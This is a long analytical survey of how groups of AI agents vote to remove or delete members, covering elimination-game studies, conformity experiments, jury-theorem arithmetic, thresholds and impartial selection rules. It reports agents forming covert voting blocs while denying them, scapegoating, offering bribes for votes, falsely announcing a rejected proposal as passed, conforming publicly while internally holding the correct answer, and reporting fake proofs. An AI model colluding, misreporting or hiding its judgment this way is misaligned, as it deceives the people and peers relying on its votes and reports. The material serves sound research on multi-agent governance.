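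In one version, the agents voted after each round on whose proposal was worst, and the agent with the most votes had to leave. The voting didn't make the essays more hostile. The average behaviour score was about 0.70, much lower than in the threatened debates without votes and about the same as with a neutral judge. Perhaps the votes, like the judge's comments, drew the agents' attention back to the task.

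Ma and colleagues conclude that the agents voted mainly on quality, because the order of elimination matched the models' positions on LMArena, a public leaderboard. That is weak evidence, since the leaderboard rankings don't measure the quality of the proposals in these debates. In debates on research proposals, Claude Opus 4 was eliminated first every time. Its proposals may have been the worst, or the other models may have disliked its style.

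The votes also became more strategic. Scapegoating, in which an agent criticises an opponent to protect itself, rose over three rounds from 0.08 to 0.42 in the essays and from 0.04 to 0.48 in the research proposals. Even the higher figures are low on a four-point scale. If one agent left in each round, only two remained by the third, so some of the increase may have occurred because each could vote only against the other.

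The experiment can't separate fear of removal from obedience to a competitive prompt, because the same few lines introduced both. Researchers could test the threat of removal and the zero-sum game separately. The agents' later answers also suggest role-play, because they changed more between settings than a settled attitude towards rivals probably would. When o3 was told that it had lost a four-agent debate, it accepted its punishment every time. After ten-agent debates, with a questionnaire that offered more options, it accepted only 1.3% of the time and otherwise accused a worse participant.

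### Alliances and returned favours

*NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) studied alliances in votes on laws. Agents read a legal dilemma. In each of five rounds, every agent proposes a rule, defends it and votes for one proposal, which can be its own. The agent whose rule wins gets ten points. If no rule wins, every agent gets five.

In groups of ten different models, most agents voted for their own rule in 15% to 33% of rounds. In groups of five copies of one model, some did so far more often, including Llama 2 (87%) and Qwen 3 (74%). Hota and Jokinen conclude that diversity reduces self-support. But the scoring also rewards self-voting, since a five-way tie gives each agent five points, while a round with a winner gives them an average of two. Copies may have found it easier to settle on a tie.

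Agents also returned favours. They voted for an agent that had just supported them in 45% of opportunities in the same-model groups and 16% in the mixed groups. Both rates are above chance, since random voting would return a vote 20% of the time in the same-model groups of five and 10% in the mixed groups of ten. The gap between the two rates partly reflects this difference in group size. Alliances in the mixed groups were also loose, with agents moving in or out of the winning bloc in 39% of the transitions between rounds.

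A fairer comparison would use groups of the same size, give no points for a tie, and hide each proposal's author from the agents voting on it. If the agents still returned favours at the same rate, they would probably be responding to the proposals and not to who wrote them.

Players bargain over removal more explicitly in a sample game that Murphy published. In the first round, XTFR and ZJLW agreed not to vote against each other, and XTFR later made a similar agreement with PXBB. When a fourth player, QSZX, complained that XTFR and PXBB were using the same phrases, the other three voted it out. Each gave a neutral reason, such as a lack of concrete standards. XTFR and PXBB then voted against ZJLW in the last elimination round and became the two finalists.

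The three mentioned their agreements openly in their speeches but called them "guardrails" and denied forming a bloc. In a real removal case, even with that much openness, observers couldn't tell whether a vote rested on the stated reason or on the agreement. A similar coalition could take over a jury. But the game is weak evidence about how agents would treat colleagues at work, because *Survivor* contestants behave in just this way and, as Murphy warns, the stakes are low.

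### Bandwagons, grudges and protest votes

Published round tables, in which models discuss whom to eliminate, give examples of these motives but don't reliably show how common they are. In one edition of Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, the prompt told the models that Claude had voted against Grok in the previous round and that Kimi had voted against Claude. Several models then cited Claude's aggression as a reason to remove it. Gemini first voted against Grok but switched its vote because of the "overwhelming consensus" against Claude.

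Claude also voted for its own removal, but it referred to "Claude" in the third person, so it may have been analysing the game without treating the removal as its own. Another participant referred to what "the benchmark" rewarded. The prompt had also supplied the grudge, so the retaliation may show only that the models recognised the kind of story the prompt had set up.

Gemini's switch may have had little to do with its peers, although it looks like a bandwagon vote. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) found that repeating an answer moved all six tested models toward that answer, even when no source was named. Naming experts as the source moved them further. To measure social pressure in a removal vote, researchers would therefore have to compare how an agent responds to a tally of other agents' votes with how it responds to the same option repeated without a source.

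An agent that refuses to vote against a peer can also contribute to its own removal. Another edition of Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate* asked six models which of them should be permanently deleted to save capacity. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 objected to condemning a peer on guesswork, and each voted to delete itself because the ballot had no option to abstain. Gemini then treated GPT-5.5's protest as consent and cited it as a reason to delete that model. GPT-5.5 lost, with four of the six models voting to delete it, including itself.

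### A test for partiality

None of these studies gives voters the same evidence about an ally and a rival and asks whether each should leave. Researchers could write a single case file, change only the identity of the subject agent, and measure:

partiality = P(vote to remove a rival) − P(vote to remove an ally)

If voters removed rivals in 60% of cases and allies in 35%, the gap would be 25 percentage points. The researchers would then repeat the test, describing the alliance without mentioning winners, survival or elimination. If the gap disappeared, that would suggest role-play or imitation. The researchers could also have the agents form the alliance by working together beforehand, instead of telling them in the prompt whom to like.

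Voters should decide separately whether the agent broke the rule and whether it should leave. If loyalty changes the first decision, the agent's allies are misreading the evidence, and independent fact-finding could help. If loyalty changes only the second, they accept that the agent broke the rule but still want to keep it, so better evidence won't change their votes.

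## Thresholds, turnout and narrow votes

Even impartial voters can disagree, so a group has to decide how many votes are enough to remove a member. Lowering the threshold removes more guilty agents but also more innocent ones. The threshold also affects how much a single vote matters, including the vote of the agent facing removal.

### The subject agent's vote

The subject agent's vote can change the outcome in either direction, as two constructed cases show. In the first, ten agents vote under a 70% threshold, and six of the other nine vote to remove the subject agent. Without the subject agent's vote, that is 67% and falls short, but if it also votes for removal, the total is seven of ten and the removal passes. In the second, six agents decide by simple majority. Three of the other five could remove the subject agent if it could not vote, but they need a fourth if it votes against removal.

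| Group and threshold | Subject agent votes yes | Subject agent votes no | Subject agent can't vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten agents, 70% | 6 of the other 9 | 7 of the other 9 | 7 of the other 9 |
| Six agents, simple majority | 3 of the other 5 | 4 of the other 5 | 3 of the other 5 |

In the group of ten, letting the subject agent vote can affect the result only if it supports its own removal, as Mira did. A no vote has the same effect as excluding the agent, because 70% of nine rounds up to seven. In the group of six, letting the agent vote can affect the result only if it votes no.

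Rounding also makes percentage thresholds stricter than they look in some small groups. A 70% threshold requires seven votes out of ten, but five out of six (83%) and three out of three. Losing members can therefore shift power. A bloc of six in a group of ten is one vote short of 70%, but if two members outside the bloc die, its six votes out of eight are enough to remove anyone else.

### Turnout and quorums

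If the threshold counts only the votes cast, a few agents can decide for everyone. Akkil and colleagues report that agents in the GPT-5-mini world of Emergence World made proposals but nobody voted on them. The proposer counts as a vote in favour, so if the town had counted only votes cast, every proposal would have passed by one vote to none.

A quorum, or minimum turnout, prevents a few voters from deciding for the whole group, but it can also let opponents block a removal by not voting. Suppose a group of ten agents requires at least six to vote and a simple majority of those voting, and five want to remove a member. If one opponent votes no and the rest don't vote, the removal passes 5–1. If that opponent doesn't vote either, the removal fails because only five agents have voted.

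A threshold based on all members avoids this problem because an absence has the same effect as a no vote. But inactive agents can then block every decision. A group that uses this rule needs a way to take agents that have stopped working off the electoral roll, and the agents that control the roll shouldn't be able to use it to remove opponents.

### Which mistakes a threshold prevents

The usual argument for deciding by vote is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and voters make mistakes independently, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows.

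The table shows how often nine independent voters would remove the subject agent if each had a 70% chance of judging it correctly, whether it was guilty or innocent.

| Votes needed | Guilty agents removed | Innocent agents removed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 90.1% | 9.9% |
| 6 of 9 | 73.0% | 2.5% |
| 7 of 9 | 46.3% | 0.4% |
| 8 of 9 | 19.6% | 0.04% |
| 9 of 9 | 4.0% | 0.002% |

Requiring seven votes instead of five almost eliminates wrongful removals, but more than half of guilty agents stay. The best threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. If guilty and innocent agents come before the group equally often, six votes are better than five when a wrongful removal is more than 2.3 times as bad as failing to remove a guilty agent. Seven are better than six only when it is at least about 13 times as bad.

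Under these odds, a narrow vote is weak evidence for removal. In a 5–4 vote, four votes on each side cancel out, which leaves the evidence of a single voter. If the subject agent was equally likely to be guilty or innocent before the vote, a 5–4 vote for removal makes guilt 70% likely, and a 7–2 vote makes it 99% likely. If only one accused agent in ten is guilty, the figures fall to 21% and 88%, so most removals by 5–4 would be mistaken.

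A narrow result is easy to distort. One supporter with a grudge can change the outcome when a removal passes with exactly the votes it needs. A removal with three votes to spare would still pass if the group discounted three doubtful votes.

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) tests how much the choice of threshold matters, using 174,384 votes from 28 models that had to approve or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to trick questions. Committees did better when their threshold reflected how serious wrong approvals were relative to wrong rejections, with average loss falling from 60.25 under simple majority to 52.50. Also accounting for the models' tendency to make the same mistakes reduced the loss to 50.77 and changed the choice of threshold in about 41% of cases.

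### When voters make the same mistakes

The jury theorem assumes independent mistakes, but language models often go wrong on the same cases. A standard formula estimates how many independent voters a group is worth:

effective voters = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of voters and r is the average correlation between their votes or errors, ranging from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always matching). Ten voters with a correlation of 0.5 provide as much information as 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8, independent voters.

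*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the formula from the variance of the vote share, which measures how much the share of yes votes fluctuates from case to case. If each of n independent voters says yes with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p) / n. Correlation multiplies that by 1 + (n − 1) × r, and the formula gives the number of independent voters whose vote share would have the same variance. As n grows, this number approaches 1 / r. With a correlation of 0.5, a group of any size is worth no more than two independent voters. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten, as *Odds Law* (2026) points out.

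The formula doesn't give the chance that a majority is right, because that also depends on how the voters' mistakes coincide. To see how correlation can affect a threshold, suppose that in half of all cases the nine voters from the earlier example reach the same verdict, perhaps because they rely on the same log, and that this verdict is right 70% of the time. In the other half they judge independently, so the correlation is 0.5.

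| Votes needed | Guilty agents removed | Innocent agents removed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 80.1% | 19.9% |
| 7 of 9 | 58.1% | 15.2% |
| 9 of 9 | 37.0% | 15.0% |

Requiring seven votes now reduces wrongful removals only from 20% to 15%, and requiring all nine hardly helps. A higher threshold protects innocent agents against scattered mistakes but not against mistakes the whole group makes together. The figures depend on how the mistakes are linked. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals, uses a model in which the voters' chance of being right varies from case to case. With the same correlation, the rate of wrongful removals in that model is 28% when five votes are required, 17.5% with seven and 7% with nine.

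Correlated errors can leave a panel of AI judges barely more accurate than its best member. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent voters with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% for independent voters.

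Kohli chose many questions on which people disagree, so some of the answers counted as errors may be reasonable minority readings. But the panel was also worth only two to two and a half voters on three other sets of questions, and its best member was more accurate than the whole panel on two of them. Cleverer ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

*SynthAVE* (2026) is more encouraging about panels. Its panel outperformed every individual judge, although the 21 judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so a model from a new family added more than another version of one already on the panel. However, Li and Hai found no clear link between family and shared errors on bad cases after controlling for the models' ability and the task. A group should therefore measure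 how often its voters err on the same cases, rather than assume that models from different families make different mistakes.

Asking the same model repeatedly adds almost no information. In *Unanimously Bullish*, three calls to a model had a correlation of 0.96 and were equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, while a majority of independent calls would have been right 64.9% of the time. Li and Hai likewise found that repeated samples from one model were nearly duplicates. If a group of copies votes 5–4, getting the same result in a second vote is weak confirmation.

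Even a unanimous panel can be wrong more often than its size suggests. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated panels of 14 advisers, each right 70% of the time. Independent advisers would all be wrong in about 0.000005% of cases. With a correlation of 0.5 between the advisers' underlying judgements, all 14 were wrong in about 1.5% of cases, or 300,000 times as often.

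### Agents that follow the majority

Shared training makes voting agents' mistakes similar even before they confer. Discussion can make those mistakes more similar, because agents tend to adopt the majority's view.

AI agents conform to the majority even when nothing is at stake. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reports an experiment in which agents repeatedly chose between two meaningless options after seeing everyone else's choices. Most of the ten models drifted towards the more popular option. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents reached agreement in groups of 1,000, the largest tested, while Llama 3 70B agents did so only in groups of up to about 30. These are old models, but the more capable ones generally reached agreement in larger groups, so newer models may conform at least as readily.

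In a follow-up, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, used opinions on which models already lean one way. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing positions and found that one formula described almost all of them:

P(agent chooses A) = ½ × (tanh[β × (m + h)] + 1)

Here m is A's lead, from −1 if everyone else opposes it to 1 if everyone supports it. h is the model's own leaning towards A, and β is the strength of the majority's pull. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1.

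Suppose A is removal, the agent leans slightly against it (h = −0.2) and β is 2. The agent votes for removal 31% of the time if the others are evenly split, and 83% of the time if 80% of them favour removal. When agents vote one after another and can see the tally, the first few votes may therefore decide the result.

A group can also keep holding a position its members wouldn't otherwise choose. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 and later removed them, but the group kept the position the stubborn agents had imposed. On another topic, where the model's own leaning was stronger, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

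Smaller minorities seem better at blocking agreement than at imposing their own view. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), making 10% of agents stubborn barely moved the average opinion but often prevented consensus. The share of groups that reached consensus fell from 100% to 0% with a Llama model and from 91.4% to 70.4% with Qwen-7B. If a decision to remove or sanction an agent had to be unanimous, a few committed allies of the subject agent could probably block it in the same way.

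### Agreement in public and in private

An agent that votes with the majority may still privately disagree. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) had 20 agents discuss workplace rules, social customs and other norms, and instructed 16 of them to oppose the norm privately. Depending on the model, 64% to 94% of these objectors supported the norm or stayed neutral in public. YS had also told them that they wanted to fit in, which partly explains the result, but conformity was still 52% to 92% when YS removed both that instruction and the suggestion that others supported the norm.

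YS then had one agent object openly and ask whether anyone else felt the same way. Public opposition rose substantially in 48% of discussions with GPT-4o. With each of the other seven models, it did so in 26% of discussions or fewer, and with Kimi-K2.7 it never did.

Soffer and colleagues found that one dissenter also did little to help models resist a wrong answer. When the majority belonged to the model's own group, a correct ally from the same group reduced conformity only from 16.7% to 16.4%. In Solomon Asch's experiments with people, one correct ally cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. A group of agents therefore can't assume that one dissenting vote will make the others more willing to disagree with the majority.

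Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked for disagreement inside the models. They asked questions such as which city is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. After a model had answered correctly, three scripted peers gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. Models switched their answers between 8% of the time (Qwen3.5-4B) and 90% of the time (Llama-3.1-8B). In three of the four models, when the model gave in, its internal activity still clearly represented the original country, Spain in this example, although nobody had mentioned it. Ni and Zou do not call this a belief, but it suggests that models can go along with a majority while still representing a fact that contradicts the majority's answer.

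Qwen3.5-4B gave in 8% of the time when it could see its first answer and 89% of the time when that answer was hidden. Other models may react differently, but this is a good reason to have voters write down a verdict before discussion and keep it visible when they vote. Secret ballots could also help, although an agent that has already heard the majority's view may still follow it in private.

### Voting or talking until everyone agrees

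A group can take a vote, or it can keep talking until enough members support one answer. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared seven procedures using groups of three Llama 3 agents. Voting did better on reasoning tasks, and consensus did slightly better on factual questions. The largest difference was on murder mysteries, the task closest to a misconduct case. Voting groups answered 54.8% correctly on average, and consensus groups 28.4%.

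Requiring more agents to agree made little difference to accuracy. On one test of general knowledge, groups were right 53.2% of the time when more than half had to agree, 54.6% when more than two-thirds had to and 54.2% when all had to. The agents usually reached consensus in one or two rounds, so the stricter rules may rarely have forced them to reconsider. When agents could vote for as many answers as they liked, they approved so many that 59% of discussions ended without a decision.

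These were small, old models, and the advantage of voting may not hold for current ones. *L-MAD* (2026) found that voting worked better on legal reasoning for models with about 8 billion parameters, because discussion made them settle too soon on a flawed argument. Models with 30 billion or more generally did better with consensus, since they could find and correct one another's errors.

A group also can't rely on reaching consensus. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked agents to settle on a number when none of them had a preference for which one. The groups often failed, and larger groups failed more often. Choosing a number is harder to coordinate than choosing between two options, which may explain why Öz's report describes much larger groups agreeing. But if removing a member requires a unanimous vote, a failure to agree may reflect poor coordination rather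 than doubt about the case.

### The voting records of Emergence World

The Claude world had the most agreement of any population in Emergence World. Its agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favour. Akkil and colleagues class any approval rate above 85% as rubber-stamping. The agents' prompt included an instruction not to vote for everything, and the constitution required them to use independent judgement.

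The 98% figure may overstate how much the agents agreed. A proposal passed automatically once six agents had joined the proposer, and the average proposal received 5.7 votes. The slowest three agents may often have had no chance to vote, and the record would look much the same if they had opposed every proposal but always arrived too late.

High approval could also mean that the proposals were good, or that agents had settled their differences before voting. The Claude world had no recorded crimes and lost no members, so its decisions can't have been disastrous. But its votes don't show that the agents would have rejected a bad proposal. Researchers could test this by proposing the removal of an agent that had done nothing wrong. If that also passed with 98% support, high approval would be weak evidence that a proposal was good.

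The other worlds show why approval rates alone are a poor measure of deliberation. According to the technology site KOCPC, 80% of votes were in favour in the Grok world, 73% in the Gemini world and 63% in the mixed world. In their web account, Akkil and colleagues place all three in a healthy range of 55% to 85%, although their paper puts the mixed world close to gridlock. Yet the Gemini world had 683 crimes, more than any other. Some disagreement may mean that voters are thinking, but it doesn't show that they are deciding well.

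Agents also tried to trade votes. In the Grok world they made about 25 offers to buy votes, but across all the worlds the researchers could verify only two deals. One was an exchange of votes, and the other a payment that the recipient returned. Few of these offers therefore changed a vote, but one successful deal could decide a removal that depends on a single vote.

### Four arguments for legitimacy

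A group that claims the right to remove a member needs to justify that right. It might appeal to its members' consent, the fairness of its procedure or the accuracy of its decisions. It might also cite members' compliance, but that supports only descriptive legitimacy. Low turnout and thin majorities weaken some of these arguments more than others.

Of the justifications for majority rule, consent depends least on how many members vote or how large the majority is. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that people who join a political community agree to accept the majority's later decisions. On this view, a 5–4 vote is as binding as a unanimous one, including for members who don't vote. But the argument applies only to those who agreed to join, so if an agent never did, even a large majority can't justify removing it on these grounds.

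Fair procedure requires, among other things, that members have an equal say and that the accused agent can answer the charge. A thin majority can meet that standard, because simple majority rule gives every vote the same weight. A supermajority rule favours those who want to keep the member, which is defensible if the group wants to give the accused the benefit of the doubt. Low turnout is a problem when members couldn't take part, for instance because they were too far from the town hall or lacked the energy to get there. It matters less if they knew about the vote and chose not to come.

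If legitimacy depends on accuracy, a thin majority is a serious weakness, since a 5–4 vote provides so little evidence. The effect of low turnout depends on who stays away. With independent voters who are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote among five is right 84% of the time, compared with 90% for nine. With correlated voters the loss may be smaller. In Kohli's experiment, five judges were on average worth nearly as much as all nine. A group loses little accuracy when four near-copies stay away, but it could lose a lot without its only member that reasons differently. Low turnout also does more harm if the agents that vote are mainly the accuser's friends and the subject agent's rivals.

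Compliance matters most for penalties that members have to enforce themselves. If a group votes 5–4 to stop trading with an agent, the four opponents can keep trading with it and the sanction may fail. The platform can delete an agent whether or not anyone accepts the decision, so the agent's compliance in that case isn't evidence that the decision was legitimate.

Members also need to know what the group decided. In the mixed world, 37 hours after the group rejected a proposal, one agent announced that it had passed, even though that agent had voted on it. Agents that believe such an announcement could enforce a penalty the group had rejected. An official record of votes would prevent this more reliably than requiring a larger majority.

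### Can agents consent?

Consent arguments are difficult to apply even to people, since most never chose the state they live under. In 1748 David Hume compared such people to a man carried aboard a ship asleep, who hardly consents to the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea. The residents of Emergence World were in a similar position, since they started with a ready-made constitution and the published rules include no way to leave for another town.

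Another problem is that someone else writes the agents' instructions, and those instructions strongly influenced how Rehm's agents voted on their own removal. People's values also come from outside, through upbringing and culture, but the person asking for their consent can't normally rewrite those values just before they answer.

The idea of consent can still be useful. An agent's consent would mean more if it stayed the same under different prompts, if the agent knew the consequences and if it could refuse without a penalty. Researchers could test all three conditions, but it would still be unclear whether current agents have interests of their own that consent could protect. Asking for consent is mainly a way to check for objections if agents have no such interests, and an answer shaped by the prompt does little to protect those interests if they do.

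A more practical basis for the group's authority is the consent of the people responsible for the agents. A company that sends an agent into a shared workspace can accept the workspace's rules, including those on removal, much as a club accepts a league's rules for its players. The group's authority then can't exceed what those people agreed to. This argument works when the agents have identifiable owners and the rules are known, but it doesn't show that the agents themselves have agreed to anything.

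### Irreversible penalties

The strongest reason to require wider agreement for an irreversible penalty is that the group can't correct a mistake. It can restore a suspended agent that turns out to be innocent, but not one it has permanently deleted along with its memory. In the example with nine independent voters, a simple majority was best if both kinds of mistake were equally bad, but requiring seven votes was best if a wrongful removal was 20 times as bad as a missed removal. Li and Hai prove more generally that the best threshold never falls as wrongful approvals become more harmful.

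Keeping a guilty agent can also do permanent damage, for example if it destroys shared data while the group waits for a seventh vote. That risk is a good reason to stop the agent quickly, but a weak reason to delete it quickly, since suspending it would also stop the damage. A higher threshold for deletion therefore makes most sense when the group has a faster, reversible way to protect itself.

A supermajority can also give the subject agent's allies a veto. In a group of ten that needs seven votes to remove a member, four allies can block the removal, whatever the evidence. If the vote must be unanimous, one ally can block it. A group can lower this risk by excluding interested agents from the vote, but when the threshold is very high, mistaking even one ally for an impartial voter could be enough to block the removal.

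Requiring a higher share of votes won't help much if the voters all rely on the same false report or copy one another. In the Claude world, where 98% of votes were in favour, raising the threshold from 70% to 90% might have changed very few results. Before an irreversible removal, the group should also require evidence that doesn't depend on the voters' agreement, such as a check of the original logs by someone who hasn't seen the tally.

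## Keeping interested agents out of the decision

Raising the threshold still lets voters with a stake in the outcome take part, so a group might exclude them instead. The legal maxim for this is *nemo iudex in sua causa*, or "no one should be a judge in their own case." Its classic statement, according to Vermeule's *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (2012), is in the law code of the Roman emperor Justinian. In 1610, an English court held that a college of physicians with power to punish unlicensed doctors couldn't be both judge and party.

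In 1651 the philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave two reasons why people should not judge their own disputes. The first is that people are presumed to act for their own benefit, which makes them unfit to judge. The second is that even if one party could judge well, fairness would require letting the other party judge too. The second reason doesn't depend on bias, so a group can exclude the agent under review without predicting how it would vote.

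### How human bodies treat the accused member

The European Union can suspend some of a member state's rights, including its vote, under Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union. According to the Council of the EU's *Article 7 procedures*, a third of the member states, the European Parliament or the European Commission can start the process. Four-fifths of the Council must then agree that there is a clear risk of a serious breach of EU values. Before any sanctions, the European Council, where national leaders meet, must agree unanimously that there is a serious and persistent breach.

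The state concerned can't vote at either stage. Article 354 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020) also excludes it from the count for the one-third and four-fifths thresholds. With 27 member states, that lowers the four-fifths requirement from 22 votes to 21. Abstentions don't block the unanimous decision, so another state can stop it only by voting no.

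The *Rules of the House of Representatives* require members of the US House to vote on every question unless they have a direct personal or financial interest in it. Apart from one or two early rulings, Speakers have held that members decide for themselves whether an interest disqualifies them. By long custom, members withdraw from questions about themselves. In one dispute over several members' seats, each member abstained on their own case but voted on the others' identical cases.

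Custom can keep politicians out of votes in which they have a conflict of interest, because they have to face voters and colleagues afterwards. Agents may not feel the same pressure, so the voting software should enforce the exclusion.

### What impartiality costs

Vermeule calls the maxim "a misleading half-truth" because public bodies often judge their own cases, sometimes for good reason. Legislators set their own salaries, and government agencies decide cases they brought themselves. Ensuring impartiality can be expensive, and it can reduce expertise, independence and what Vermeule calls institutional "energy", the motivation to act at all. Sometimes no impartial judge is available. When every American federal judge has a stake in a case about judges' pay, courts apply the "rule of necessity", which lets judges hear a case if all of them would otherwise have to stand aside. Vermeule doubts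 that this is always necessary, since a court could decline to hear the case.

Suppose six agents must decide whether one of them, A, deleted B's work. B is the accuser, C is A's partner and D competes with A for credit. Excluding everyone with a known stake leaves only E and F, who may know little about the case and could split 1–1. If sharing a model also counts as a conflict and all six run on the same one, nobody is left to vote. Nobody is left when resources are short either, because every voter then has a stake.

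Vermeule's argument from expertise is weaker here than it is for judges. When a judge steps aside, the court normally loses her knowledge of the case, but B can testify without voting. The argument from energy is weaker for the same reason. The DeepMind agents that reported fake proofs may have been motivated by their stake in the result, but they could have made the same reports without a vote on the penalty.

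The argument from independence doesn't apply well to AI agents either. The nineteenth-century judge Joseph Story defended letting each house of Congress expel its own members, because an outside body with that power could threaten the house's independence. Independence matters for a legislature because it is supposed to check other parts of government. A group of agents usually has no such role, and the people responsible for it may want someone outside the group to be able to intervene.

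Expense is a more serious problem. Vermeule gives the example of local tennis tournaments, which can't afford referees for the early rounds, so players call the balls on their own side. Each player has a reason to be fair because the opponent can retaliate, but self-serving calls become more common as the match nears its end. Agents that take turns judging one another might do the same when they know a run is about to end.

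A group can also let interested agents vote but protect the subject agent by requiring more than a bare majority for removal. At the convention that drafted the US Constitution, James Madison argued that a bare majority might abuse the power to expel members of Congress during "emergencies of faction", and the delegates required a two-thirds vote. Gouverneur Morris objected that a few members could then protect someone who deserved expulsion.

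For the group of six, the best compromise is probably to exclude A and B, hear evidence from both, and let the other four vote. C and D still have interests, but those interests favor opposite outcomes. Vermeule's general advice is to add precautions only while each one does more good than harm, and in a small group each further exclusion removes a larger share of the remaining voters.

### Ballots that can't help the voter

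Barring agents from voting on themselves isn't enough when the group must choose whom to remove. In ancient Athens, citizens could vote to expel a fellow citizen. *Impartial Selection with Predictions* (2025) points out that a citizen who feared expulsion would have voted for whoever already seemed likely to get many votes, whether or not that person deserved it. His vote could help that person get more votes than he did. An agent that has to name a peer for removal can protect itself in the same way.

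A selection rule is impartial if an agent's ballot can't change its own chance of being selected. Alon, Fischer and colleagues (2009), in *Sum of Us*, state the condition for every agent i and every pair of voting records G and G′ that differ only in i's votes:

P(i is selected | G) = P(i is selected | G′)

Their paper is mainly about choosing popular or trusted members, and it assumes that each agent cares only about whether it is selected. The same mathematics applies when votes are accusations and the selected agents are removed.

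Alon and colleagues satisfy the condition by dividing the group at random. Suppose six agents must remove one member. A, B, C and E name D, while D and F name A. The method then works as follows:

1. A coin toss for each agent puts it in one of two halves. Say A, B and D land in the first half, and C, E and F in the second.
2. The software discards votes between agents in the same half. That eliminates A's and B's votes against D, and D's vote against A. C and E still count against D, and F still counts against A.
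3. Another coin toss decides which half loses a member.
4. The agent in that half with the most remaining votes leaves, and alphabetical order breaks ties. If the coin picks the first half, D leaves with two votes to A's one.

D can't save itself by voting differently. Its vote counts only in the other half, and the coin decides which half loses a member.

If the coin picks the second half, however, C, E and F all have no votes, and C leaves because its name comes first. Nobody accused C of anything. Over all possible divisions, the chances for this set of votes are:

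| Agent removed | Votes received | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| D | 4 | 42.4% |
| A | 2 | 33.1% |
| B, C, E or F | 0 | 24.5% in total |

Alon and colleagues prove that the selected agent has, on average, at least a quarter as many votes as the most-named agent. The guarantee is a quarter because each vote against the most-named agent has a 50% chance of crossing between the halves and counting, and the coin has a 50% chance of picking that agent's half. Here the average is about 2.4 votes out of 4, well above the guarantee. When a group selects many members at once, a version with more subsets gets close to the best possible total. For a single selection, no impartial lottery can guarantee more than half of the most-named agent's votes, according to *Impartial Selection with Predictions*.

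These guarantees make sense for awarding a prize, where an undeserving winner does limited harm. They are poor protection for an agent that could lose its place, since one in four removals in the example removes an agent that nobody named. A group could reduce this risk by removing the selected agent only if it has a minimum number of votes from the other half. The rule would still be impartial, but the group would sometimes remove nobody.

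### Why a fixed rule without a lottery fails

Under an impartial rule, an agent's own ballot can't affect whether it is removed. Alon and colleagues prove that if an impartial rule always gives the same result for the same votes, it can't guarantee that the selected members have at least some votes whenever anyone does. Suppose A and B accuse each other, nobody else is accused, and the rule removes A. If B then withdraws its accusation, the rule still can't remove B, because only B's own ballot has changed. It therefore has to remove someone else, even though B is now the only agent accused.

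The result holds however many members the group selects, even if it keeps everyone but one. Alon and colleagues compare this case to a version of *Survivor* in which members vote for someone they trust. For example, a group of three agents must remove one, and its rule removes C when nobody votes. If A and B each decide whether to vouch for C, there are four possible combinations, and C should stay in the three where somebody vouches for it. A's own choice can't affect whether A stays, so the combinations in which A stays come in pairs, and the same is true of B. The total number of stays across the four combinations is therefore three plus two even numbers, which is odd. But two agents stay in each combination, so the total must also be eight, which is impossible under any rule.

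In *Impartial Nominations for a Prize* (2013), Ron Holzman and Hervé Moulin proved that when every agent names exactly one other, no impartial rule without a lottery can always select an agent that everyone else names and never select one that nobody names. In a group of three, no such rule can meet even the first requirement. Suppose A names B, B names C and C names A, and the rule removes A. If A switches its vote to C, A must still be removed, because its own vote can't affect whether it is removed. But both other agents have now named C, so the first requirement is broken unless the rule removes C instead.

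They also showed that if an impartial rule of this kind counts only how many nominations each agent gets, ignoring who cast them, it must select the same agent whatever the votes are. The software that counts the ballots therefore needs a record of who cast each one, even if the members can't see it.

These results matter most when resources are short and a fixed number of members must leave. In a misconduct case, the group can judge each agent against a standard instead of against the others. Each of the six agents could face a separate ballot and leave if at least four of the other five vote against it. This rule needs no lottery, and no agent's votes affect whether it stays, as long as the group holds all the ballots at once. Otherwise, an agent could use an early vote to remove someone who would later vote against it.

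Random division also doesn't stop agents from helping each other. Two allies in different halves can agree to vote to remove other agents, which lowers the chance that either ally will have to leave. Alon and colleagues prove that no rule can both resist such deals, even between two agents, and do much better than choosing at random. When a group of six chooses one member, a rule that resists these deals can guarantee at most a fifth of the top agent's votes, while a random choice guarantees a sixth. Copies of one model might coordinate like this without communicating, if they reason in the same way about whom to spare.

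*Impartial Selection with Predictions* aims to improve results by giving the selection rule a prediction of which members are most suitable, while keeping some guarantee in case the prediction is bad. For a removal, the prediction might come from an independent check of the logs, but whoever supplied it would gain influence over the result.

### Paying for honest reports

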